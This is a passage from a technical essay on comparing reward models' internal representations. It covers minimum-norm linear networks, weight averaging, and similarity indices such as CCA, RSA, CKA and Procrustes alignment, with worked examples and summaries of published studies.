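The effects of noise follow from where it enters. Noise in the inputs passes through both layers, so the added error is proportional to the size of W₂W₁, and the hidden layer's arrangement makes no difference. The error on new data also depends only on that product. By contrast, the hidden states multiply any noise in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any noise in W₁. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is

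(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P,

where P is the number of examples and c does not depend on the weights. Minimum-representation-norm solutions are the only ones that minimise it. Good performance on unseen data thus gives no reason to expect two of these networks to have similar hidden states, but tolerance of disturbed weights does.

Nonlinear networks have some of the same freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST handwritten digits, starting from small weights. Its similarity matrix reflected the ten digit classes. They then altered the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

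That test preserved the labels but not the exact outputs, so they also tried changes that preserve the outputs. They rescaled neurons, duplicated them, added neurons with no outgoing weight, or altered the input weights in directions absent from the training images. Noise in the weights hurt the networks with rescaled, duplicated or added neurons more than it hurt the originals, though duplication did less harm because some of the noise averaged out. Noise in the inputs hurt only the networks with altered input weights. Without noise, none of the changes raised the test error.

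Two models can also have identical hidden states but compute different functions, since changing W₂ alone changes only the output. Liu and colleagues' edit to reward heads does this in practice. It changes which responses a model scores higher, but an index computed on hidden states would show the original and edited versions as identical.

### When the output is a single number

In a minimum-weight-norm solution, the hidden states span no more dimensions than the output does. A reward model's output is one number, so S shrinks to a single number s, V to a unit vector v, and R to a unit vector u in the hidden space. The hidden state is then

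h = √s (v · x) u = (score / √s) u.

All hidden states lie on one line through the origin, so the hidden representation has rank one. Each state's distance from the origin is proportional to its score. The dot product between two hidden states is the product of their scores divided by s, so the similarity matrix contains no information beyond the scores.

Suppose responses have two features, quality q and length l, and the score is 4q. The network with the smallest sum of squared weights computes the hidden value 2q and doubles it, for a sum of 4 + 4 = 8. Another network computes the hidden state (2q, l) and applies the head (2, 0), for a sum of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Both give every response the same score, but length can be decoded only from the second network's hidden state. Braun and colleagues' theorem assumes squared error, but this part of the argument also holds for the Bradley-Terry loss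 in a linear network, because it concerns only the smallest weights that produce a given scoring function.

Large fine-tuned reward models need not behave like this. If they did, comparing their hidden states would be an indirect way of comparing their scores. These models start from a pretrained language model's weights, which already encode grammar, facts and much else that the score may not need, and little in fine-tuning pushes them to erase it. Adam may also steer training away from the minimum-norm solution. Singh reports that gradient descent from small weights tends towards low-rank solutions while Adam does not, and that in transformers Adam learns attention updates of higher rank.

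Liu and colleagues' results show that the final hidden states of Skywork's model clearly do not have rank one. Their edit makes the head penalise certain shifts in the hidden state that it used to reward. If all hidden states lay on one line, every shift between them would lie along it, and the edit would reverse all of the model's preferences. But the model's accuracy on the untargeted flaws barely fell.

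### What a head could read and what it does read

A result from 2026 seems to conflict with the claim that identical hidden states can support different functions. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved that representational similarity implies functional similarity, though not the reverse. They call hidden states Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a task with correct answer Y if

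I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Here I is conditional mutual information, so the equation means that neither set of hidden states has information about Y that the other lacks. For representational similarity, the input X replaces Y. The implication follows because the answer to any deterministic task is a function of the input, so hidden states with the same information about the input also have the same information about the answer.

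Hidden states may contain information that a simple head can't extract. Almudévar and Ortega therefore give a second version that counts only usable information, which is what a chosen family of predictors, such as linear maps, can recover. They tested it on 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers by fitting a map from one model's hidden states to another's and passing the result to the second model's head. As representational similarity approached its maximum, the chance of keeping at least 95% of the second model's accuracy approached 1, but accuracy was often just as high when similarity was low. They didn't test transformers, so it's unknown how well these findings apply to language reward models.

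The two results are compatible because "function" means different things in them. Braun and colleagues mean the output of the network's actual head, while Almudévar and Ortega mean what the best available head could extract. With the earlier hidden state (2q, l), a reward model with the head (2, 0) ranks responses by quality, and one with the head (0, 1) ranks them by length, so the two may choose opposite winners for a prompt. They are still functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense for every task, because their hidden states are identical.

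If two reward models have highly similar hidden states, their heads could therefore express similar preferences, but they may not. Similarly, finding length in a hidden state with a probe doesn't establish that length affects the score. The hidden states nearly determine the preferences only in the rank-one case, because they then lie on a line, and a linear head can do little more than rescale them or reverse their order.

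Almudévar and Ortega also recommend fitting maps in both directions. A map can turn (2q, l) into 2q by dropping the length l, but no map can recover l from 2q.

### Reward models with a common ancestor

Fine-tuning starts from a particular set of weights, and so from a particular labelling of the axes. To test how well training preserves this labelling, Sweeney paired the coordinates of two models so that their activations correlated as strongly as possible, regardless of sign. Between models and their fine-tuned or further-pretrained descendants, 96.2% to 100% of coordinates paired with the same coordinate in the other model. The method also recovered the models' lineage. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent on every coordinate, a close relative of that parent on 91.5%, and a model from the previous generation on 0.2%.

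A model's activations can change even when the labels of its basis directions stay the same. When Sweeney applied a sparse autoencoder from Qwen2.5-1.5B to the version specialised for mathematics, the reconstruction error was 67% of the variance. Fitting a new alignment first raised the error to between 82% and 112%, so relabelling did not explain it.

None of those models was a reward model. The best evidence for reward models comes from averaging their weights. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, varying the data order, learning rate and other settings, then averaged them parameter by parameter into a single reward model. This can work only if corresponding parameters play roughly the same role in each model. If a model were averaged with a copy whose hidden state and head had been rotated by 180°, the resulting hidden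 state and head would be zero and every response would get the same score, even though the original and the copy agree on every score.

Ramé and colleagues tested pairs of reward models on 92,000 comparisons between summaries unlike those in training. At every mixing proportion, the mixed model was at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies. An AI judge also preferred summaries from a policy trained with an averaged reward model over those from a policy trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

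Ramé and colleagues then swapped a quarter of the training labels. The model with averaged parameters fit fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores. Their explanation relies on a shared basis. Suppose a fraction p of runs learn a feature, each with the same direction for it. Averaging scores gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging parameters multiplies both the computation of the feature and the head's weight on it by p, so its contribution is p². A feature learned by half the runs therefore keeps half its influence in the ensemble but only a quarter in the averaged model. This is why averaging parameters reduces the influence of single runs' quirks, such as memorised errors, more than averaging scores does.

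Averaging is a fairly coarse test of shared coordinates, because models that have barely moved from their common starting point pass it easily. Failing it doesn't prove that the bases differ, either. Ramé and colleagues note that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch even when they start from the same random weights, and so in the same basis.

Google later used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). *DogeRM* (2024) extended the method by merging a reward model with a language model fine-tuned from the same base on specialist material, keeping the reward model's head.

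*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined a text-only reward model with an image-processing model, both descended from Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark of preferences about images, where guessing gives 50%, the text reward model scored 38.9% and the image model 42.9%. Plain averaging of the two scored 51.0%, and the best of the more elaborate merging methods scored 59.7%. That method scored only 44.5% without the images, so a head trained only on text was using visual information. This would be hard to explain if the two models had unrelated coordinates. Still, 59.7% is a modest score, and plain averaging barely beat guessing.

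*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averaging independently pretrained models gave nearly random performance, whereas averaging worked well in continued pretraining. Some of the damage comes from mismatched coordinates and signs. When Sweeney averaged two small language models trained from different seeds, the loss peaked 1.68 above the level expected from the two originals. Aligning the coordinates and signs before averaging cut this excess to 0.42.

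Starting from the same model doesn't guarantee that two models will merge well. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that merging two 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning made them worse at arithmetic word problems with every method tried, while merging two trained on worked examples helped. These models were all policies, and it's unclear whether reward models trained in different enough ways would behave similarly.

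Comparing raw directions is reasonable for reward models with a common ancestor, but similar hidden states are weak evidence of similar preferences, because much of the similarity existed before either model saw any preference data. Changing the sign of a model's reward head, for example, would reverse every preference without changing the hidden states.

Comparing the heads themselves is more informative, but two heads can agree on every score and still have a low cosine. This happens when they differ in directions along which the hidden states hardly vary, much as W₂ in Braun and colleagues' general solution can have any weights along hidden directions that the data never occupy. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the hidden states, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* did for probes within one model, keeps directions with little variation from dominating the result.

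## Similarity indices: CCA, RSA and CKA

Separately pretrained reward models have no shared coordinates in which to compare their heads, and their hidden states may differ in length. A similarity index doesn't require matching one model's coordinates to the other's. The researcher runs the same n responses through both models, stores model A's hidden states as the rows of a matrix X and model B's as the rows of Y, and subtracts each column's mean. The index reduces X and Y to one number, usually between 0 and 1, without using the reward heads.

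### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) begins with a search for one weight vector per model. The aim is to make the two weighted sums of activations correlate as strongly as possible across the responses, and the correlation achieved is ρ₁. The search then repeats among weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, up to the width p of the narrower model. The usual summaries are the mean of these correlations and the mean of their squares,

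R² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / p = ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖² / p.

Here Q_X and Q_Y are whitened versions of X and Y, scaled so that each column has length 1, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Whitening determines each matrix only up to a rotation, which doesn't change the sum of squares, so CCA gives the same result after any invertible linear map of either model's hidden states.

CCA gives directions in which the hidden states barely vary the same weight as directions in which they vary a lot, even if the small ones are mostly noise. Two variants reduce the influence of small directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) applies CCA only to the principal components that account for a fixed share of the variance, often 99%. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain mean of the correlations ρᵢ with a weighted mean, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ, where αᵢ measures how much of model A's activity the i-th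 weighted sum accounts for. PWCCA is not invariant even to rotation, because αᵢ is computed by adding up absolute values over neurons, and rotating model A changes those values. Kornblith and colleagues showed that using squares instead turns PWCCA into the share of A's variance that a linear regression on B explains, which is unaffected by a rotation of A or any invertible linear map of B.

### RSA and linear CKA

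Neuroscientists devised representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare measurements with no common units, such as brain recordings of different kinds. It first computes the distance between every pair of responses inside each model. It then correlates the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 distances, usually by rank:

RSA(X, Y) = rank correlation of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) with d(yᵢ, yⱼ), over all pairs i < j.

If three responses lie at distances 2, 3 and 4 from one another in model A, and the same pairs lie at 10, 40 and 41 in model B, the RSA score is 1 because the order is the same. With Euclidean distance, RSA ignores rotations, shifts, uniform rescaling and anything else that preserves the order of the distances. The analyst's choice of distance affects what RSA ignores. Cosine distance, for example, changes when all the hidden states shift.

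Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. For each model, one tabulates the dot product of every pair of centred hidden states. One then multiplies the matching entries of the two tables, adds up the products, and divides by the geometric mean of what each table gives when multiplied with itself. The sum of products equals the sum of squared dot products between every neuron in A and every neuron in B, which gives a shorter formula:

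CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Another version replaces the dot product with an RBF kernel, a function that falls off with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth.

Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote linear CKA in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ be the i-th component of X, as a unit vector with one entry per response, and λᵢ the variance it accounts for. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. Then

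CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

Mean squared CCA is the same double sum without the λs and μs, divided by p. CKA therefore weights each overlap by variance, while CCA weights all overlaps equally.

| Index | Any invertible map | Rotation | Uniform rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| SVCCA | ignores only if the retained components span the same subspace | ignores | ignores |
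| PWCCA | can change | can change | ignores |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | can change | ignores | ignores |
| Linear CKA | can change | ignores | ignores |

### As many dimensions as examples

Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index with CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps can't distinguish representations once their width reaches the number of examples. This limits the apparent advantage of ignoring invertible maps of the final hidden states, which can leave every score unchanged. Suppose X and Y each have p columns and n linearly independent rows, with p at least n. We can add p − n rows to X to form a square invertible matrix X′, and extend Y to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y. An index that is invariant to A must therefore treat X and Y as the same representation.

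On 4,000 responses, Skywork's 4,096-entry hidden states would generally get a perfect CCA score against those of any other model of the same width. Even with more responses than entries, mean squared CCA between two unrelated sets of hidden states averages about p/n, where p is the number of entries and n is the number of responses. With 4,096 entries, that is 0.41 for 10,000 responses, and lowering it to 0.05 takes about 82,000 responses.

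Kornblith and colleagues raised a second objection to CCA, which more data would not resolve. CCA ignores how much variance lies along each direction, but that variance is informative because networks trained from different random seeds develop similar large principal components. Two networks that match only in their largest components can therefore get the same CCA score as two that match only in their smallest.

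Their best-known experiment tested this on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one at the same depth. With linear CKA, it was 99.3% of the time, compared with 10.6% for mean squared CCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and at most 15.1% for SVCCA. Guessing among the nine layers would be right 11% of the time. These results made CKA the standard index for several years.

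The gap was much smaller on transformers, which language reward models are built on. In ten translation models, every index did far better than chance. In the residual stream, which a reward head takes as input, mean squared CCA matched 95.2% of layers and linear CKA only 73.6%. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth should be most similar, and it doesn't check whether the networks behave alike.

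### An unrewarded feature that dominates the index

A small example shows how much the indices can disagree with one another and with the scores. Model A's hidden state has two uncorrelated features, a with variance 100 and b with variance 1. Model B's hidden state has the same a and a second feature c, which has variance 1 and is unrelated to a and b. Model A's score is b, and model B's score is c.

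The covariances between A's features and B's are 100 for the shared feature and 0 for every other pair, so

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 10,000 / 10,001 = 0.9999.

CCA finds one perfect correlation and one of zero, so the mean square is 0.5. The correlation between the scores is 0.

| Measure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | Do the models lay the responses out in the same way, judged mostly by the directions of greatest variation? |
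| Mean squared CCA | 0.5 | How much of one model's hidden state can a linear map recover from the other's, counting every direction equally? |
| Correlation of scores | 0 | Do the models score responses alike? |

All three values are correct. Of the two variants of CCA, PWCCA gives 0.91 because a has ten times the standard deviation of b. SVCCA gives exactly 1 because a accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so the usual 99% threshold discards b, the only feature that affects the score.

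If both heads read a instead, CKA and CCA stay the same and the scores correlate perfectly. If the models share the small rewarded feature but not the large one, CKA drops to 0.0001 even though the two models give every response the same score.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Real networks also keep useful information in low-variance directions. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model with 768-entry hidden states, starting with the smallest, and tracked how well a linear probe could still read a sentence's sentiment. They counted an index as detecting the damage once it gave a larger distance between the original and damaged layers than between the original and the same layer of a BERT trained from another seed. They also tested Procrustes distance,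 the mismatch that remains after the best rotation.

| Index | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (originally 80%, chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA was the least sensitive because it gives the largest components the most weight. When two representations differ only in the sizes of their components, CKA depends on the products of their squared sizes. PWCCA was more sensitive but less specific, that is, it also reacted strongly to changes that should hardly matter. The PWCCA distance was greater between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT.

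A change of seed isn't always harmless, though. Ding and colleagues took 100 BERTs fine-tuned from one pretrained model, whose accuracy on a set of trick questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. They measured how well each index, computed on ordinary sentences, tracked differences in that accuracy. The rank correlations were 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. So the models' hidden states on ordinary sentences carried some information about their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

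The correlations largely disappeared when the pretraining seeds also differed. No index then had a rank correlation above 0.25 with differences in accuracy on questions about antonyms, or above 0.13 on questions about numbers. Of these tests, this one is the closest to comparing reward models with separately pretrained bases on responses unlike those in training.

### Changing CKA without changing the output

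Insensitivity is one way for CKA to mislead. It can also fall sharply when nothing relevant has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when a group of hidden states moves a distance c in one direction while the rest stay put. As c grows, the CKA between the original and altered versions approaches

f/(1 − f) × ‖m‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D.

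Here f is the smaller group's share of the examples, m is that group's original mean, and D is the effective number of dimensions in which the hidden states vary. It doesn't matter which group moves, because centring removes the difference. If the smaller group is one response out of 10,000, f is 0.0001 and the limit is usually close to zero, even though the other 9,999 hidden states keep their positions relative to one another.

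Such a move can leave every reward score unchanged. With the reward head (2, 1), for example, shifting any group of responses along (1, −2) changes no score, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. In a similar test on an image classifier, Davari and colleagues moved the representations of one class of images without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and modified representations fell to almost zero, but a single linear classifier was still over 90% accurate on both.

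They also retrained a classifier to give chosen CKA values between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.4% after they made every pair of layers as dissimilar as possible, and 85.5% after they made every pair as similar as possible. They also made the grid of CKA values look like a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy never below 85.3%. In one altered network, they found that training had moved a set of images from a single class away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

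These failures took deliberate effort, and Davari and colleagues say they may never arise in many applications. They advise the most caution when only the developer knows how a model was trained, as with many open pretrained models. A related problem can occur in language models without any manipulation. A few of their hidden-state coordinates take extreme values, and if these values vary between responses, they can dominate linear CKA whether or not the reward head uses them.

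High CKA values can also be misleading. In the early layers, a classifier trained on real labels had high CKA with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. But the three networks' image filters were very different, and probes showed that they weren't equally useful.

### High scores for unrelated models

The width theorem doesn't apply to CKA, but too few examples still inflate it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, considered two unrelated sets of hidden states, of widths d₁ and d₂, that vary equally in every direction. With n examples, the sum of squared covariances between them averages d₁d₂/(n − 1) instead of zero. For two models of width d, this puts linear CKA at about d/(d + n), so two sets of random vectors with 4,096 entries would get a CKA of about 0.80 on 1,000 responses. Real hidden states vary mainly along fewer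 directions, which lowers this baseline to about 0.09 if the effective dimension is 100.

Researchers often compute CKA for every pair of layers and report the highest value. This adds to the problem, because deeper models have more pairs to choose from and so tend to get a higher maximum.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They compute the index, then recompute it many times after randomly reassigning model B's hidden states to the wrong inputs. If τ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

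(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

When the score is the best match over layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and repeat the whole search for each shuffle. The method works for any similarity index.

They used it to re-examine a popular claim that language and image models grow more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, calibration cut the correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for an index that counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the two models share, and whose chance level depends on the number of neighbours instead of the width. More capable models were more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but there was little evidence that they were more alike in the distances between inputs.

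A debiased form of CKA removes much of the same error without shuffling. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models' hidden states, adding random noise to one representation raised ordinary CKA, while the debiased version stayed near its noise-free level. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that the usual correction accounts for having too few inputs but not for having too few recorded neurons. Having too few neurons is more of a problem for brain recordings than for reward models, where anyone with the weights can read every neuron. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most forms of CKA stabilized at 10,000 images, while an RBF version with a narrow bandwidth needed 30,000.

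Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails for grouped examples unless the shuffling respects the groups, and preference data are grouped by prompt. If responses are shuffled across prompts, two models could score above the shuffled baseline just by distinguishing cooking questions from coding questions. Shuffling only among the responses to each prompt tests whether the models share anything about the responses themselves.

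### Choosing an index and the inputs

Benchmarks have not identified a single best similarity measure. *ReSi* (2024) used six tests to compare 24 measures on image, language and graph models, and presents its results as guidance on which measure suits which domain or architecture. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which reuses the benchmark's 14 architectures and seven datasets, says the performance of such measures is very task-dependent. An earlier survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), also found no measure that did best throughout.

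Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, asked how well an index separates families of models. They compared 35 image models from six families, such as supervised convolutional networks and self-supervised transformers. They scored each index by d′, the gap between average similarity within and between families, divided by the typical spread:

d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √(½(σ²_within + σ²_between)).

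RSA scored 3.95, soft matching (which pairs up individual neurons) 3.59, Procrustes alignment 3.03, and unrestricted linear prediction of one model from the other 2.02. Among the three methods that fit a map, those that gave the map more freedom separated the families less well. Wu and colleagues did not test CCA or CKA, but CCA might also separate them poorly because it allows every invertible map.

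They acknowledge that the test assumes families ought to separate. That assumption is unsuitable for reward models. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that architecture was the main predictor of both CKA and Procrustes similarity among image models. An index that sorts reward models neatly by their base model may therefore mostly reflect what they inherited from it.

The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of index. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this on speech, where two resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a plane. This gives an independent check on whether a model arranges the vowels correctly. Over 15 languages, pretrained speech and audio models beat simple spectral features by 0.0545 on RSA. Changing which vowels were compared, with their number fixed, changed that gap by 0.146 on average, while going from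 five vowels to 28 changed it by only 0.005. These choices altered the ranking of languages but not the ranking of models.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) criticizes CKA because its values have no intuitive meaning. Khaous and Wisniewski's study offers a remedy, which is to measure reference points along the scale. The pretrained models had a median RSA of 0.90, untrained networks with similar architectures 0.50, and a model trained only on images 0.33. An RSA of 0.5, which sounds like moderate agreement, is thus no higher than the value for untrained networks. For two reward models, the natural reference point is the similarity between their base models before preference training, measured on the same responses.

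Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of index hardly matters for sufficiently hard tasks. They consider networks with no spare capacity, whose task uses every neuron. If two such networks match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, the individual neurons in the earlier layer must also match, apart from order and scale, so a strict index and a lenient one would agree. Large reward models are unlikely to meet the condition of no spare capacity, because they keep so much from pretraining. The indices do agree for the smallest linear networks that compute a single score. The hidden states of these networks lie on one line, so linear CKA and mean squared CCA both equal the squared correlation between the two models' scores.

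### Evidence that CKA tracks behaviour

Despite its weaknesses, CKA can predict some of language models' behavior. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had 23 open language models play eight games in pairs. Four games rewarded cooperation, including one where a player gave a one-word hint to help the other guess a secret word and one where both players decided how much to pay into a shared pot. The other four were creative tasks such as writing stories and haiku. For each pair of models, the team averaged linear CKA over all pairs of layers, using 1,000 passages of general text unrelated to the games.

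Model pairs that were more similar cooperated better and produced less novel writing. The predicted number of correct guesses was 66.2% higher at the highest CKA in the sample than at the lowest. The pattern held after the team controlled for model size and differences in ability, and when they used debiased CKA or other sets of text. Similarity in early layers had the strongest association, so the team suggest that a shared grasp of words may be the main cause.

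The 276 pairs include each model paired with itself, and the highest value, 0.92, comes from Phi-4 playing Phi-4. The headline figure therefore partly reflects the difference between pairs of identical models and pairs of different ones. The study is correlational and included no reward models, but it shows that an index computed on unrelated text can carry information about behaviour. However, a language model's words draw on much of its hidden state, whereas a reward model's score uses a single direction in it.

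### Weighting by the reward head

CCA and CKA ignore the reward head, but both amount to averages over possible heads. For CCA, model A gets a random head, with every direction equally likely after whitening, and linear regression predicts its scores from model B's hidden states. If A is no wider than B, the average share of variance explained is the mean squared CCA correlation. For linear CKA, both models get random heads without whitening, and the squared covariance between their scores is averaged. Dividing this by the geometric mean of the two models' own averages, each computed with two random heads on the same model, gives CKA.

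A reward model has one particular head, which may not behave like a random one. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, CKA is 0.9999 because a random head on either model would produce scores that depend mostly on the shared feature, but the actual heads ignore that feature.

Without the head, an index can show whether two reward models arrange responses in similar ways. If CCA is high on enough responses, a new head on one model could also reproduce most of the scores that a random head on the other would give. Both results help us judge whether findings about one model's features are likely to carry over to another, but neither shows whether the models prefer the same responses.

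The most direct way to include the head is to replace each hidden state with its score, w · h. The matrices X and Y then have one column each, and linear CKA becomes the squared correlation between the scores. But this compares only the models' outputs, not how they arrive at them. Squaring also hides the sign, so models with opposite preferences get a CKA of 1.

Kornblith and colleagues suggest that weights other than variance may suit other questions. One possible compromise is to replace each component's variance λᵢ in the CKA formula with the variance it contributes to the score, λᵢ(w · eᵢ)², where eᵢ is the component's direction in the hidden space. In the example, this weighted index is 0, and it would be 1 if both heads read the shared feature.

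This version measures whether two models base their scores on the same features, which they can do even when their scores differ. Suppose both models have a feature f with variance 4 and an uncorrelated feature g with variance 1. One scores responses by f + 2g and the other by f − 2g. Each feature contributes a variance of 4 to each score, so the weighted index is 1, but the scores have a correlation of 0 because g raises one score and lowers the other. The weighted index also depends on the principal components, so stretching the hidden states can change it, though rotating them can't.

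Prompt offsets would distort both weighted versions. Subtracting the average hidden state of each prompt's responses before the calculation removes them.

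## Procrustes and other fitted maps between models

Finding out how model B's reward head would behave on model A's hidden states requires an explicit map between the two sets of coordinates, and a similarity index gives only a number. Procrustes alignment is the strictest common way to fit such a map, because it allows only a rotation.

### Finding the best rotation

As before, the rows of X and Y hold the hidden states of models A and B for the same n responses, with each column's mean subtracted. Suppose both models have the same width. We want the rotation Q that brings YQ as close as possible to X. The squared error is

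‖YQ − X‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀYᵀX),

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotating Y doesn't change its size, so the best Q is the one that makes the trace largest.

Apart from a constant factor, YᵀX is the cross-covariance of the two models. Its singular value decomposition, USVᵀ, pairs up directions. Each column of U is a direction in B, and the matching column of V is its partner in A. The singular values s₁, s₂, … on the diagonal of S measure how strongly each pair varies together. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into

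s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …, where Z = VᵀQᵀU.

Z is a product of rotations, so it is a rotation too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives

Q = UVᵀ.

In a four-response example, model A's hidden states are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and model B's are the same points turned 90° anticlockwise. YᵀX then has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0) and singular values 8 and 2, and UVᵀ is a 90° clockwise turn. This turn also takes the toy model's rotated head (−1, 2) back to (2, 1). When the models differ in width, the recipe matches only as many directions as the narrower model has.

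### The distance that remains

At the best rotation every zᵢᵢ is 1, so the squared Procrustes distance is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …).

This is an instance of a general theorem, which *L1-norm Principal-Component Analysis of Complex Data* (2017) states: the sum of a matrix's singular values is the largest trace that any rotation can reach. Dividing by the sizes of X and Y gives a similarity P, which is 1 for a perfect fit. Linear CKA uses the same singular values but squares them:

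P = Σsᵢ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖), CKA = Σsᵢ² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

As Yamins and Nayebi point out, CKA therefore depends more than P on the strongest shared directions. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) confirmed this by perturbing one principal component at a time. P varied in proportion to the component's variance, while CKA varied with the square of that variance.

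In the earlier example, two models share a feature with variance 100, and each also has an unrelated feature with variance 1. Their CKA is 0.9999, and their P is 100/101, or 0.990. P is about a hundred times further from 1 than CKA is, but most people would read either value as near-perfect agreement.

CKA must be extremely close to 1 to guarantee that a rotation fits well. Yamins and Nayebi proved a bound on the error that remains after the best rotation and uniform rescaling. For two models with 4,096-entry hidden states and an effective dimension of 100, the bound limits the unexplained variance to about 40% at a CKA of 0.999 and gives no guarantee at 0.99. Real fits may be much better than this worst case.

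Conversely, an exact fit does not guarantee a high CKA or P if the map can be any linear one. Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that compute the same function from two features. One network has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, while the other has one copy of the first and M of the second. A linear map converts either network's hidden states into the other's exactly, but their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1). For M = 10, CKA is 0.20 and P is 0.57.

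### Why a freer map proves less

Ridge regression drops the requirement that the map be a rotation. It finds the matrix W that minimises ‖YW − X‖² + α‖W‖², where the second term penalises large weights. Adding a constant vector makes the map affine. Without the penalty, an affine map fits the examples used to fit it at least as well as a rotation does. But it can also stretch directions, and so scale up a weak feature in one model until it matches a strong feature in the other. A good fit therefore shows that a linear map can recover the information, but not that the models arrange responses similarly.

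Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, measured the trade-off on small language models, each trained on a single language. They ran translated sentences through 36 pairs of models, fitted maps on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. For retrieval, they counted how often a mapped sentence was closest to its own translation.

| Map | Mean squared error | Correct translation retrieved |
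|---|---|---|
| None | 2.258 | 0.2% |
| Rotation | 0.689 | 88.7% |
| Affine map | 0.439 | 81.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.456 | 80.9% |

The freer maps had lower error than the rotation but retrieved fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the freer maps distort angles to reduce the squared error, whereas a rotation preserves them. Retrieval rose from 0.2% with no map to 88.7% after the rotation, but CKA stayed at 0.713 because rotating can't change it.

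In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared five methods of carrying labelled features from one language model to others. A rotation again did best, both at finding related features and at steering. They fitted the maps on 500,000 text samples and evaluated them on another 500,000.

A rotation can be too strict for reward models, because it can't undo the stretching that the final normalisation layer's gains allow. The simplest remedy is to fold the gains into the reward head and fit the rotation to the hidden states before the gains are applied.

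### Carrying a reward head across

Under a rotation, heads transform in the same way as hidden states, so B's head w becomes w̃ = Qᵀw in A's coordinates. The bias needs a correction because the fit subtracted each model's mean hidden state, μ_A or μ_B. The new bias is

b̃ = b + w · μ_B − w̃ · μ_A.

Suppose B has the head (−1, 2), no bias and a mean hidden state of (−1, 3), so the mean gets a score of 7. The carried head is (2, 1). If A's mean hidden state is (5, 0), the carried head alone would give it a score of 10, and the new bias of −3 lowers that to 7. With a single output, this correction shifts all scores equally, so it never changes which response scores higher. It matters for a classifier, which has a separate bias for each class, or for an ensemble that takes the minimum score.

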